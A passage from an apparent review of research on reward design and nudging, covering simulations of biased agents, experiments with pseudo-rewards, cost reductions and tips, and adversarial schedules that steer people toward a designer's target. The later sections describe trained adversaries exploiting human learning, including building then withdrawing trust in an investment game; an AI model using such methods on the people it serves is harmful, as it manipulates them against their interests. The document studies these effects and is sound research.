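The same simulations covered agents with $\tau=1$ whose rewards were either unrelated or opposite to the designer's. The algorithms could still induce the behaviour the designer wanted, but she generally needed a larger budget. For reward modification, Yu and Ho extended the range of budgets to 20 times the optimal payoff, and for nudges to the optimal payoff itself.

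A rough calculation shows why reward modification requires such large changes. The reward table has 400 entries, one for each square and direction. Turning a reversed table into the designer's own would mean changing most entries by about 0.5 on average, for a total change of about 200, while her payoff over 20 steps can't exceed 20. She doesn't have to correct the whole table, but the agent's random moves can take it to many different squares, and she has to correct the rewards in each one.

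Nudges avoid this problem because the designer pays only for moves the agent makes. Even so, a retailer who paid for coupons out of her profits and spent a budget equal to the optimal payoff would have nothing left.

### A patient who may give up

Nofshin and colleagues study a designer with a wrong or incomplete model of the agent. The designer is an AI system, such as a physiotherapy app, that can raise a person's discount factor or reduce the burden of an exercise session for one step at a time. It has to learn which intervention works before the person gives up, possibly within only tens or hundreds of interactions.

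They therefore give the AI a very simple model of the person, which they call a chainworld. It has the same structure as the physical therapy example in the first section. A session imposes a burden $c$ on the person and moves them one stage forward with probability $p_g$. Reaching the goal is worth $r_g$, and dropping out is worth a smaller amount $r_d$ for the relief it brings.

The person plans perfectly for their own discount factor $\gamma$. If they keep exercising from $m$ stages away, their value satisfies

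$$V(m)=-c+\gamma\big[p_g V(m-1)+(1-p_g)V(m)\big],$$

since each session either succeeds or leaves them where they were. Solving this from the goal backwards gives

$$V(m)=r_g\,q^m-c\,\frac{1-q^m}{1-\gamma},\qquad q=\frac{\gamma p_g}{1-\gamma(1-p_g)}.$$

Each extra stage shrinks the value of the goal by a factor of $q$ and adds to the burden of reaching it. The value of skipping every session has a similar formula, which reduces to $\gamma p_d r_d/(1-\gamma(1-p_d))$ if the person never slips back, where $p_d$ is the chance of dropping out after a skipped session. Comparing these two plans is enough, because a person who finds it worthwhile to persist at one stage will also find it worthwhile at every later stage.

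Suppose a patient has $\gamma=0.8$, and that $c=1$, $r_g=20$, $r_d=1$, $p_g=0.5$ and $p_d=0.1$. The app can raise $\gamma$ to 0.9 or reduce the burden to 0.6:

| Stages from the goal | Value of persisting, no help | With γ raised to 0.9 | With burden reduced to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2.81 | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| 5 | −1.71 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.06 | 3.44 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 6.43 | 3.81 |
| Value of skipping | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

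At six stages from the goal, neither intervention gets the patient to exercise. At five, only raising the discount factor works. At four, both interventions work, and the app should choose the one with the lower cost. At three or fewer, the patient needs no help.

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan for a chainworld always has three windows, any of which may be empty: the person is too far from the goal for the AI to help, close enough for it to help, or in no need of help. If interventions carry a large penalty, the AI should start only when the person is closer to the goal. But a person who skips sessions never gets closer, so an AI that waits for this effectively never helps them.

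The intervention windows can differ greatly between people. In one example, a very impatient person ($\gamma=0.1$) has a burden of 2, and the AI should intervene only at the last stage before the goal, by raising the discount factor. If the burden is 0.3 instead, the AI should reduce the burden at the first two stages, use either method at the next two, and do nothing at the last.

### When a simple model is good enough

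An AI can choose good interventions without a fully accurate model of the person. Nofshin and colleagues call two models equivalent if they lead to the same best interventions, even if they describe the person's rewards or behaviour differently. In the earlier fork example, the same payment gets both the hyperbolic agent and the patient agent that values the prize at 2 to go Right, so a designer who only wants that outcome can treat the two agents alike.

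Nofshin and colleagues prove that a chainworld can stand in for any model of a person whose best intervention plan has the three windows. This includes people who become less likely to quit as they approach the goal, people whose progress depends on several measurements that a single scale can summarise, and people who may suddenly drop out for one of several reasons, such as a new injury. If an intervention backfires on someone, it has no effect in the equivalent chainworld, since the AI should avoid it in both cases.

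The theorem guarantees that a suitable chainworld exists, but the AI still has to find it. A chainworld has 11 unknown numbers, including the strength of each intervention, regardless of how many states the true environment has. To test whether this makes learning fast enough, Nofshin and colleagues simulated 200 people for 15 episodes each. They compared the chainworld method with two general learning methods, always using the same intervention, and choosing interventions at random. They reported results only for simulated people whom an AI with perfect knowledge could get to the goal.

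When the simulated people fit the chainworld model, the method soon did as well as an AI with perfect knowledge. A general method that learned the value of each intervention directly needed hundreds of episodes to do better than random choice. Another general method, which learned how people moved between states, did worse as the number of states grew, and on large grids it was no better than random choice even after 15 episodes.

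Nofshin and colleagues then broke the model's assumptions in 12 ways that the theorem doesn't cover. The table gives the AI's average reward in the sixth episode for five of them. Higher is better.

| How the simulated person differs from the model | Chainworld, small difference | Best alternative, small difference | Chainworld, large difference | Best alternative, large difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
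| Value of the goal varies | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Discount factor varies | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Softmax choice | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Burden varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Distance to the goal is wrong | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

With small differences, the chainworld method did best in nine of the 12 tests, but it lost much of its advantage with large ones. For softmax choice, the small difference corresponds to $\beta=20$ and the large one to $\beta=5$, so a fairly modest amount of noise was enough to remove much of the benefit of having a model.

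Variation in the burden hurt every method, including the AI with perfect knowledge. A patient may find the same exercise easy one day and unbearable the next, so an intervention that usually works may fail on a bad day. Nofshin and colleagues suggest measuring things that predict the burden, such as mood.

The chainworld method did clearly worse than an alternative only when it had the wrong distance to the goal. In this test, the person moved on a grid and the AI had to reduce their position to a single number. A wrong distance to dropping out did less harm. When the difference was small, the method scored −10.1 and the best alternative scored −15.6. An app that can track only one of these distances should therefore track how close the patient is to recovery rather than how close they are to quitting.

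The design of these comparisons somewhat favours the chainworld method. None of the alternatives used a different psychological model, so the tests show that some knowledge of how people approach a goal is better than none, but not that this model is the right one. Nofshin and colleagues also broke only one assumption at a time, while a real patient would probably break several.

### The price of a safety margin

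A designer who expects small errors in her model can choose rewards that work despite them. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu and colleagues do this by finding rewards with the largest possible margin, as described earlier. Their simulations compare this method with a standard one that finds optimal rewards without considering errors.

The designer is again the defender with decoys. She can add up to 4 units of reward to the decoys, while each real target is worth 1 to the attacker. Two of the three environments are grids on which a move goes sideways 20% of the time. The third is a network of computers with one real target and two decoys. The defender's payoff is 1 if the attacker reaches a decoy, discounted for the time this takes.

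| Environment and method | Reward added | Payoff if ties go her way | Payoff if ties go against her | Payoff at β = 100 | Payoff at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid, standard | 3.72 | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.0009 |
| 6 × 6 grid, robust | 3.99 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.429 | 0.0013 |
| 10 × 10 grid, standard | 2.90 | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.484 | 0.0002 |
| 10 × 10 grid, robust | 4.00 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.489 | 0.0012 |
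| Network, standard | 1.22 | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.446 | 0.407 |
| Network, robust | 4.00 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.583 |

On the network, the standard method loses more than half of the defender's payoff if the attacker breaks ties against her. The robust method loses nothing, but it adds more than three times as much reward. The extra reward may not matter to a defender, because a more tempting decoy need not cost her more. A designer who pays the rewards in money would have to decide whether the protection is worth the extra expense, because the method doesn't compare the two.

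On the network, the attacker can misjudge the added rewards by a total of up to 1.333, a third of the budget, without changing the defender's payoff. On the two grids, the limits are only 0.087 and 0.061, about 2% of the added reward, so the defender must know very accurately how the attacker values the decoys.

When achieving the best possible payoff uses the whole budget and leaves no margin, a cautious designer might prefer a slightly lower but more certain payoff. The method doesn't search for one, because it is restricted to rewards that can achieve the best payoff.

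It can also fail when the designer can't place rewards where she wants the agent to go. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, she wants the agent to pass through a certain square but can add a reward only at the agent's destination. Two routes lead to the destination, and only one goes through her square. Since the reward makes both routes equally attractive, it can't influence which one the agent takes, however large it is. Wu and colleagues extend their guarantees to designers with other goals, but they leave open when a robust solution exists for those designers.

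The extra computation is manageable for problems of this size. The search for the largest margin took 10 to 20 steps on a laptop, and each step took between a fraction of a second and six minutes. The smaller grid had the slowest steps, so the number of squares is a poor predictor of running time.

A margin protects the designer less well against an agent that is much noisier than she expects. On the 10 by 10 grid at $\beta=10$, a defender who knew the attacker's noise level could get 0.194, while the robust method gave her about 0.001. This is probably because the attacker's equations model noisy choice as a bonus for acting randomly, and the game ends when the attacker reaches a target or a decoy. With enough noise, the attacker can gain more by wandering and collecting the bonus than by reaching any target or decoy.

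### What the simulated agent leaves out

In all three sets of simulations, the agent follows the modeller's equations. The collapse results from one way of modelling imperfect choice, and a real attacker is unlikely to wander around a network because it values randomness. A defender who treated the collapse as a forecast could make bad decisions.

This limits Yu and Ho's simulations the most, because they use the same model to compute the interventions and to simulate the agent's response. Their results show that the algorithms find good interventions for short-sighted and hyperbolic agents, but the results would be the same even if no real person discounted the future in either way.

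Nofshin and colleagues vary the agent, but their simulated patients always respond to a successful intervention the same way, however often the app repeats it. They acknowledge that people tend to respond less and less to repeated digital interventions. A small change to the example above shows how much this could matter. Suppose the patient starts five stages from the goal and the app can only raise their discount factor. If every intervention raises it from 0.8 to 0.9, the patient is certain to reach the goal. The app has to intervene four times on average before the patient is three stages away and continues without it.

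Suppose each intervention has half the effect of the previous one, so that the discount factor rises to 0.9 the first time, 0.85 the second and 0.825 the third. A patient who makes no progress in the first session skips the next one, and the later interventions are too weak to bring them back. A patient who does make progress will exercise at most twice more before the interventions stop working, unless one of those sessions brings them to the third stage from the goal. The chance of success falls from 100% to 37.5%.

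A designer can't use a simulation to determine which of these patients she is dealing with. She also can't use it to learn whether imagining the future raises a real person's discount factor by 0.1 or not at all, since that number is an assumption in a chainworld. Simulations are more useful for finding interventions that are likely to fail. When the burden varied a great deal, even an AI with perfect knowledge did badly with simulated patients whose behavior otherwise followed its equations, so there is little reason to expect better results from an app that can't distinguish a patient's good days from their bad ones.

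## Studies with people whom the designer wants to help

Real people may not follow the equations that simulated agents follow, so a designer needs to test her interventions on people too. The simplest case is one in which she wants what they want. In all the laboratory experiments in this section, the designer wanted the participants to do well by their own standards. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

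### Grids with hidden squares

Yu and Ho tested the algorithms of *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* on 300 workers. Each worker played six games on 10-by-10 grids, much like those in the simulations. Every square had a reward, and a worker's total determined their bonus. Yu and Ho made the workers short-sighted by hiding most of the board. Workers could see one, two or three squares ahead, with two games at each distance, and Yu and Ho modelled them as agents with $\tau$ of 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

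The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups. The baseline group played the original games. The second group saw rewards modified by the algorithm. The third group saw the original rewards and, at certain moments, a message that moving in a particular direction might earn them a bonus. The designer's budget was large enough to get the best possible behaviour from an agent that followed the model exactly.

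| Group | Cost in points | Average gain in points | Moves the short-sighted model predicted | Moves the standard model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 53.8% | 33.2% |
| Modified rewards | 73.7 | 142.9 | 54.2% | 36.9% |
| Action nudges | 50.3 | 119.2 | 68.7% | 45.9% |

Both interventions helped. As in the simulations, a designer who assumed that people are rational would miss these gains. Nudges gained her about 2.4 points per point spent, compared with 1.9 for the other intervention. If she had to subtract her costs from her gains, however, the two would be almost equal, at about 69 points each.

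The short-sighted model predicted people's moves much better than the standard model. Guessing among the four directions would be right about a quarter of the time, so the standard model was only slightly better than chance in the baseline group. But that model assumes a player who knows the whole board, which these workers could not see. The comparison therefore shows that people use the information in front of them, not that they are short-sighted by nature. With a full view of the board, they might have needed much less help.

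The nudge messages also complicate the result. In the theory, a nudge does not affect what the agent expects later, but a worker who can see only the adjacent squares and is offered a bonus for going left may reasonably conclude that something good lies to the left. Yu and Ho think this extra information probably explains why workers in the nudge group followed the model's predictions more often. To find out how much of the gain came from the bonus, and so whether the designer needed to spend her 50.3 points, they would have needed another group that received the same directions without a bonus.

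### Pseudo-rewards in a flight game

Lieder and Griffiths tested their pseudo-rewards, which are meant to give the best action the highest immediate reward, in a game where a player flies a plane between six cities and gains or loses points on each flight. The round has a one-in-six chance of ending after every flight. The best route is a loop of four flights that earn 140, −30, −70 and −30 points, for a profit of 10. No other strategy makes a profit in the long run, but people tend to avoid this one because of the flight that loses 70.

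The players did not know that some of them saw altered rewards. Lieder and Griffiths scored all of them by the true rewards and analysed the results of 186 people:

| Rewards on the player's map | Median score per round |
|---|---|
| True rewards | −18.75 |
| With pseudo-rewards based on the exact value of each city | 5.00 |
| With pseudo-rewards based on a rough estimate of those values | −5.00 |
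| With 50 points for each flight towards the most profitable city | −21.25 |

A perfect player would average about 9 points. With the exact pseudo-rewards, the best flight from each city showed a profit of 2 and every other flight showed 0 or less, so players no longer had to plan. They also decided faster, in 1.14 seconds instead of 1.72. The rough estimate, which used only a city's distance from the most profitable one, still helped significantly.

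In theory, the bonus in the last row is risky because it has no matching deduction for flying away from the target. It made a loop of three flights look better than the best route. On the map, the loop appeared to earn 37 points per lap and the best route 26, although the loop's true profit was zero. Many players followed the loop, and at one of its cities, players chose the correct flight less often at the end of the game than at the beginning.

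A designer can seldom change the actual payoffs, so the next experiment used stars, which had no cash value but raised a player's level in the game. A perfect player would average $0.90 per round. Without help, the median player lost $0.73. When the pseudo-rewards were part of the payoffs, the median player gained $0.42. When the number of stars equalled a flight's payoff plus its pseudo-reward, the median player gained $0.17, which is not significantly different from $0.42. When the stars showed only the pseudo-reward and players had to add it to each flight's payoff themselves, most of the benefit disappeared. The median player lost $0.50, which is not significantly better than the result without help.

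The stars that worked were close to action suggestions, because the instructions told players that they would earn the most by always taking the flight with more stars. Lieder and Griffiths expect direct instructions to undermine people's motivation, which is one reason they prefer points. But they had no group that was just told which flight was best, so the experiment can't show whether stars work better than plain advice.

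### Pseudo-rewards for real work

Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues then studied procrastination. They offered people $20 for writing five essays within ten days. Anyone who did not finish all five would get only $3 for each hour's worth of completed work. A to-do list app showed the essays and the points for each one. To compute the points, the researchers treated the list as an MDP in which each finished essay brings the writer closer to the $20 but takes time and effort. Other workers had rated how unpleasant each essay would be, and the more unpleasant ones earned more points.

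| To-do list | People | Share who finished all five essays |
|---|---|---|
| No points | 29 | 58.6% |
| The same points for every essay | 28 | 53.6% |
| Computed points | 28 | 78.6% |
| Computed points, displayed as dollars | 26 | 92.3% |

Taken together, the computed points raised the completion rate from 56.1% to 85.2%. The groups were small, so the difference between points and dollars may be due to chance, but the overall effect probably is not.

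Almost all of the benefit came from getting more people to finish their first essay. The computed points raised that share from about 60% to 87%. Of the people who finished one essay, 95% finished all five, with or without the computed points. Few quit halfway, unlike the agents in Kleinberg and Oren's examples, probably because the 20 dollar payment stayed the same while the remaining work shrank, giving writers more reason to continue after each essay.

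Giving every essay equal points had no effect, but a designer might do just as well with a simple rule, such as giving more points for longer tasks. The last experiment tested that rule. The list now had ten essays, split between two projects that required about the same amount of work. Finishing one project earned 20 dollars and finishing the other earned 1 dollar.

| Points | Worked on the 1-dollar project | Finished the 20-dollar project |
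|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 34.9% |
| In proportion to length | 41.9% | 37.2% |
| Computed | 11.1% | 42.2% |

Points for length rewarded the nearly worthless project as much as the valuable one. The computed points were negative for the essays in the 1-dollar project, which kept most people from wasting time on them. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the computed points helped people get more of the important work done. In a survey that 49 participants answered, those with computed points did not feel less free or more manipulated than the others.

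The designer had an unusual advantage in both experiments because she was paying for the work and knew exactly what each project was worth. With a real to-do list, someone would have to put a value on tasks such as revising for an exam or ringing a relative before an app could compute any points, and the quality of the points would depend on how accurate those values were.

### Badges and apps outside the laboratory

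Websites use similar rewards on a much larger scale, usually without computing them. In 2013, Anderson and colleagues found that users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, did more of the activity a badge rewards as they came close to earning it, and less once they had it. A badge therefore seems to work like an intermediate reward on a long task, which stops motivating an agent once the agent has collected it.

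This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment, because the site did not assign badges at random. Users are most likely to reach a threshold during a period when they happen to be active. Their activity would then seem to peak around when they earn the badge, even if they didn't care about it.

An app can also help people commit to a plan. *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting* describes one that young people in Cape Town used to plan social activities such as going to a football match. The app reduced unsafe activities, and the resulting risk of exposure to violent crime, by 50%. This result is encouraging for apps that help people plan in advance, but it provides little evidence about apps that must learn when to step in, like the physiotherapy app that Nofshin and colleagues simulated.

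### Making it cheaper to think

People may also choose badly because comparing their options takes effort. In that case, a designer can leave the rewards unchanged and make the most useful information easier to find. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) computes which information is most useful.

Callaway and colleagues model thinking as a decision process. The states are the person's beliefs about the options, and the actions are mental steps that improve those beliefs but take effort. At each point the person either takes another step or stops and picks the option that looks best. The model assumes that people judge each step as if they had to choose right after it, and take it if the expected benefit exceeds the effort. For example, a person who expects a fact to improve their choice by 2 points won't find it out if doing so takes 3 points of effort, but will if the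 designer reduces the effort to 1 point.

The designer chooses a reduction $\lambda_c$ in the cost of each mental step $c$ to solve

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{payoff of the choice}-\text{cost of thinking}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_c\lambda_c\le Z,$$

where $Z$ limits how much she can change. No reduction may make a cost negative. She could also maximise the chance that the person picks one particular option, and the same method would work.

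To test this, Callaway and colleagues recruited 150 people for a game in which mouse clicks stand in for mental steps. Players chose among six gambles. Each gamble had three possible payoffs, depending on the colour of a ball drawn from a machine, and players could see how likely each colour was. Most of the payoffs were hidden, and revealing one cost between one and four points. Revealing everything would have cost 36 points on average, and the designer could reduce the costs by 6 points in total. For each player, the reductions were computed in about half of the games and random in the rest.

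| Average per game | Random reductions | Computed reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Points spent on revealing payoffs | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Payoff of the chosen gamble | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Net earnings | 81.55 | 89.66 |

People chose better gambles and spent less on finding them. A player who picked gambles without looking would have earned about 76 points, so the computed reductions more than doubled the benefit of looking.

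The comparison fairly tests where to reduce the cost of information, since both groups had the same total reduction. But the designer knew all the hidden payoffs when she computed the reductions, so she could have told players which gamble was best. The experiment doesn't show how well that would have worked. Outside the laboratory, she would also have to infer people's mental steps from their behaviour, because they don't reveal those steps by clicking on boxes.

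Callaway and colleagues later applied their model to more familiar nudges, including defaults and suggestions, in *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023). In one experiment, players chose between baskets containing different numbers of several types of prize, each with its own value. Players paid to see how many of each type a basket held. In half of the games, they could accept a default basket before looking at anything. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value.

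Two papers that gave the same task to AI systems also report how people behaved. According to *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, people chose the fullest basket 51% of the time when it was not offered as a default and 88% of the time when it was. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) estimates that the default raised people's earnings from 160.91 to 174.92 points per game, where random choice would earn 150 and the best possible play 183.64. The default was therefore good advice on average, and it saved people the cost of looking. It would have been poor advice in a game where one type of prize was worth far more than the others and the fullest basket contained few prizes of that type.

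### Tips in a simulated kitchen

All these designers told people something about every choice they faced. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) instead look for a single tip that a worker can remember.

Players in their experiments managed a virtual kitchen that had to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The workers have to chop the meat, cook it and plate the burger, in that order. The chef is fast at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is in between. The best possible time is 20 steps. In a harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the best possible time for the remaining two workers is 34 steps.

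The algorithm begins with records of how earlier players behaved. For each possible tip $\rho$, it goes through every recorded move $a$ in a situation $s$ where the tip applies and adds up

$$Q^*(s,\rho(s))-Q^*(s,a),$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the player goes on to play perfectly. The best tip is the one with the largest total. A tip about a frequent but harmless mistake gets a low score. The method assumes that people follow the tip and that following it barely changes which situations they get into.

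Bastani and colleagues compared this tip with two others. One came from a simpler algorithm that looked for the most common difference between people's play and perfect play. The other was the tip that earlier players most often recommended.

| Source of the tip | Full kitchen | Kitchen without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Main algorithm | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Simpler algorithm | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |
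| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |

The experiments were preregistered, with 1,317 people in the full kitchen and 1,011 in the harder version. In the full kitchen, players with the main algorithm's tip took 22.5 steps in their last round, and 35% of them played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups, including one without a tip. The tip made a bigger difference once the chef had left. Players who had it finished their last round in 37.1 steps on average, and 19% played perfectly, while less than 1% did in every other group. Players without a tip needed four rounds to play as well as those with the tip did in their first round.

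People were most willing to follow the tip from earlier players. Many would have done the same without it, since players who saw no tip also tended to let the server cook once. The main algorithm's tip looked wrong because the server needs 12 steps to cook a burger while the sous-chef needs 8, and players had just learned in the full kitchen to keep the server away from cooking. Few followed this tip at first, but the share who did more than doubled over four rounds. Players didn't know where their tip came from, so distrust of algorithms can't explain their reluctance. They seem to have judged the tip by whether it made sense to them, and changed their minds as they gained experience.

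In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, by contrast, a person's adherence level is the same for every recommendation. A designer who used the model here would have to estimate a separate level for each tip and update each level after every round.

The simpler algorithm's tip supports another part of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's theory, their proof that good advice can do harm by leading people into situations they handle badly. When the chef had left, the tip to have the sous-chef plate twice made players slower than no tip, even though it matches the best plan. Plating comes late in the game, and the tip did not address the main bottleneck, cooking. Players told to let the server cook twice often worked out the plating for themselves, but players told about the plating did not work out the cooking.

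### Paying people to take advice

If people ignore good advice, a designer might pay them to follow it. Bastani and colleagues tried this with another 1,496 people in the harder version of the game. Everyone got the main algorithm's tip. For the first two rounds after the chef left, some people were also paid to follow it, some read that successful players had followed it, and some got both. The table compares these groups with people who got only the tip. It covers the last round, when the extra encouragement had stopped.

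| Encouragement | Increase in the share following the tip | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 18 percentage points | 0.4 |
| Payment and the example of others | 13 percentage points | 0.01 |
| The example of others | 8 percentage points | −0.2 |

Another group, which the game introduced to the tip gradually, followed it about as often as people who had only the tip.

Payment changed people's behaviour, even after it stopped, but hardly improved their performance. Part of the reason is that the average includes everyone whose behaviour the payment didn't change. If only the additional followers benefited, each of them saved about two steps. But this can't explain why the combined encouragement raised the share of people following the tip by 13 percentage points but saved almost no steps. Bastani and colleagues suggest that many people ignored the tip because they didn't know how to fit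 it into the rest of their plan. Paying them to let the server cook twice doesn't teach them what the sous-chef should do in the meantime.

Designers who use action nudges should watch for this problem. Yu and Ho's method avoids it by calculating how much of the designer's budget each action would use at each step, so that the designer can induce the whole plan. A designer who can induce only one action should choose one that still helps if the person then carries on as usual.

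### The average effect of ordinary nudges

Most choice-architecture nudges do not come from an algorithm, and their effects vary widely. Automatic enrolment raised participation in American retirement plans from 49% to 86%. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites a study in which letters comparing households' electricity use with their neighbours' reduced consumption by about 2%.

Published studies probably exaggerate the typical effect of a nudge, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a nudge that worked than one that failed. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that corrects for this and estimates an average effect of $d=0.04$, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Here $d$ is the difference between the average outcomes with and without the nudge,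 in standard deviations. At $d=0.04$, about 51.6% of people with the nudge would do better than the median person without it, compared with 50% if the nudge did nothing. Several influential findings about nudges have also turned out to be false.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that earlier work overestimated how well nudges work, but they warn against giving up on them too soon. They point out that companies also use nudges against people's interests, and that people would be less prepared for these if they believed nudges never work. They recommend measuring the effects of nudges in well-controlled experiments.

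The average also hides differences between nudges. On the same scale, the change in retirement plan participation is roughly $d=1$, about 25 times the corrected average. The corrected average can be near zero even if a few nudges work very well, provided that many others do nothing. A designer considering a default should therefore look at evidence on defaults in similar decisions.

The figure of 0.04 covers only choice-architecture nudges, which by definition exclude payments. Payments do not necessarily work better, however. In Denmark, automatic contributions to retirement accounts increased saving far more effectively than tax subsidies did, according to research cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. Each dollar the government spent on subsidies produced only one cent of additional saving.

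An average over many different nudges also doesn't measure what a designer gains by computing the right one for a particular decision or person. In Callaway and colleagues' game, people earned 8 points more with computed reductions in cost than with random ones, although both used the same budget. However, none of these experiments fitted the intervention to an individual. Yu and Ho set the workers' short-sightedness themselves, the pseudo-rewards were the same for everyone in a group, and Bastani and colleagues chose tips that would help the weaker players as a whole.

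The correction for publication bias is still a reason to be cautious about computed interventions. The people who invented each method also tested it, usually on a task they had designed to suit it. Lieder and Griffiths replicated their main finding from the flight game in a second experiment, but ran each to-do list experiment only once.

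## Experiments in which the designer's aim is not the person's

A designer can use the same methods to steer people towards a goal they do not share. Researchers have measured how far this can go, mostly with a task whose two options are equally good overall. If most people prefer the same option by the end, the designer is the likely cause.

### A hundred choices between equal options

The task comes from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), by Dan and Loewenstein. A person chooses between two options 100 times and earns a small sum whenever the chosen option carries a reward. Before each choice, the designer places a reward on one option, both or neither, and she must place exactly 25 on each option over the 100 choices. She wants the person to choose one of the options, the target, as often as possible. The person sees whether the chosen option carried a reward, but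 not whether the other one did.

The target and the other option each give 25 rewards to someone who chooses that option every time. The designer can't change these totals, so she can only decide when the rewards appear. Dan and Loewenstein compare her to the organiser of a lecture series who knows which speakers are the most interesting and wants to spread them over the year to keep attendance high. This is reward modification in the sense used earlier, but the agent has to learn the rewards from experience.

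The designer can fix the whole schedule in advance or react to the person's choices as they make them. About $6\times10^{46}$ fixed schedules satisfy the rule, so she can't simply try them all. One idea from psychology is that first impressions last, which suggests putting all the target's rewards at the start and all the others at the end. Alternatively, she can compute a schedule from a model of how people learn. Dan and Loewenstein tried both on a simulated Q-learner, an agent that keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and usually picks the higher one:

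| Schedule | Target choices, fixed schedule | Target choices, reactive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the others last | 55% | – |
| Computed for a Q-learner | 64% | 70% |
| Computed for a different model of learning | 53% | 52% |

As with biased agents, a designer with the wrong model of the learner lost most of her influence. The simple idea from psychology did better than a schedule computed from that model.

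### An opponent trained on a copy of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, avoided choosing a model of learning by hand. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a neural network to the choices of 484 people who did the task with ordinary schedules. The network has a small memory, which it updates after every choice and reward, and it predicts the next choice.
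2. Train a second network, the adversary, to place rewards against the first one. The adversary scores a point whenever the first network chooses the target. This takes far too many games to play with real people.
3. Let the adversary play against new people. The first network no longer makes choices, but it follows each person's history, and the adversary uses its memory to decide where to put the next rewards.

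The adversary steered 70% of choices to the target among 157 new people, compared with 76.4% against the network it had trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can push the fitted network into situations that its training data did not cover, where its predictions are less reliable.

The adversary mainly works by placing unwanted rewards when people are likely to miss them. If a person is 90% likely to choose the target next, a reward on the other option has only a 10% chance of being found. A designer who placed all 25 unwanted rewards at such moments would expect the person to find 2.5 of them, compared with 12.5 for someone choosing at random. The person must first develop that strong a preference for the target, so in one simulation the adversary began with an unbroken run of rewards on it. It then rewarded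 the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later without changing the person's preference much. When the person tried the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

The adversary also adapted to people who tend to alternate. Someone who tries the other option and finds nothing usually returns to the target on the next turn, so the adversary put a reward on the other option for that turn, when the person was unlikely to collect it. This got rid of a reward that would otherwise draw the person away from the target. In Albers and Kraft's task graphs, by contrast, an uncollected reward can draw an agent onward.

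How well these tactics work depends on who is playing. Against a Q-learner, the adversary trained on Q-learners achieved 73.4%, while the one trained on human data achieved 55.2%. Against the network fitted to people, the adversary trained on Q-learners achieved 58.1%.

### Errors and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method in two other tasks. In one, people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for 90% of them but not for the other 10%. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and unlike in the first task, it received no information about the person's responses. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people are more likely to press by mistake, but did not bunch them all together, because a run of rare shapes would have kept people alert. The 139 people given this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people given a random order.

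The other task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and handed over some amount. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary decided what share to return. One version of the adversary maximised its own earnings. It returned a lot in the early rounds to build trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that returned random amounts.

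The second version aimed to make both players' total earnings equal. If the adversary returns $r$ in a round, the person ends with $20-x+r$ and the adversary with $3x-r$, so they are equal when

$$r=2x-10.$$

The adversary cannot close the gap when $x$ is below 5, so this version also made generous repayments early on to encourage larger investments. It significantly reduced the gap in earnings. Dezfouli and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can serve cooperative ends. But an equal split can leave the investor worse off. Each player gets $10+x$, so someone who invests 8 ends the round with 18, less than the 20 they could have kept. The designer chose equality as the goal without asking the investors whether they wanted it.

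### The competition

Dan and Loewenstein invited researchers to submit schedules for the 100-choice task to their Choice Engineering Competition, which had one track for fixed schedules and another for reactive ones. They recruited 3,521 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom faced a single entry. They assigned more workers to the better entries to rank the leaders more reliably.

Two 2025 papers on the results make claims that seem to conflict. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the organisers concluded that mathematical models shape choices better than psychological intuition does. The most effective schedule in their analysis used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as repeating the last choice and following recent trends. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues based the winning entry, RaCaS, on a psychological idea instead of a fitted model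 of learning.

The claims fit together once the tracks are separated. RaCaS reacted to people's choices, so the CATIE schedule can only have been the best of the fixed ones:

| Entry | Track | Based on | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS (two versions combined) | Reactive | Liking for patterns | 69.8% |
| Best fixed schedule | Fixed | CATIE | About 65% |
| Best fixed schedule from the RaCaS team | Fixed | Intuition | About 64% |

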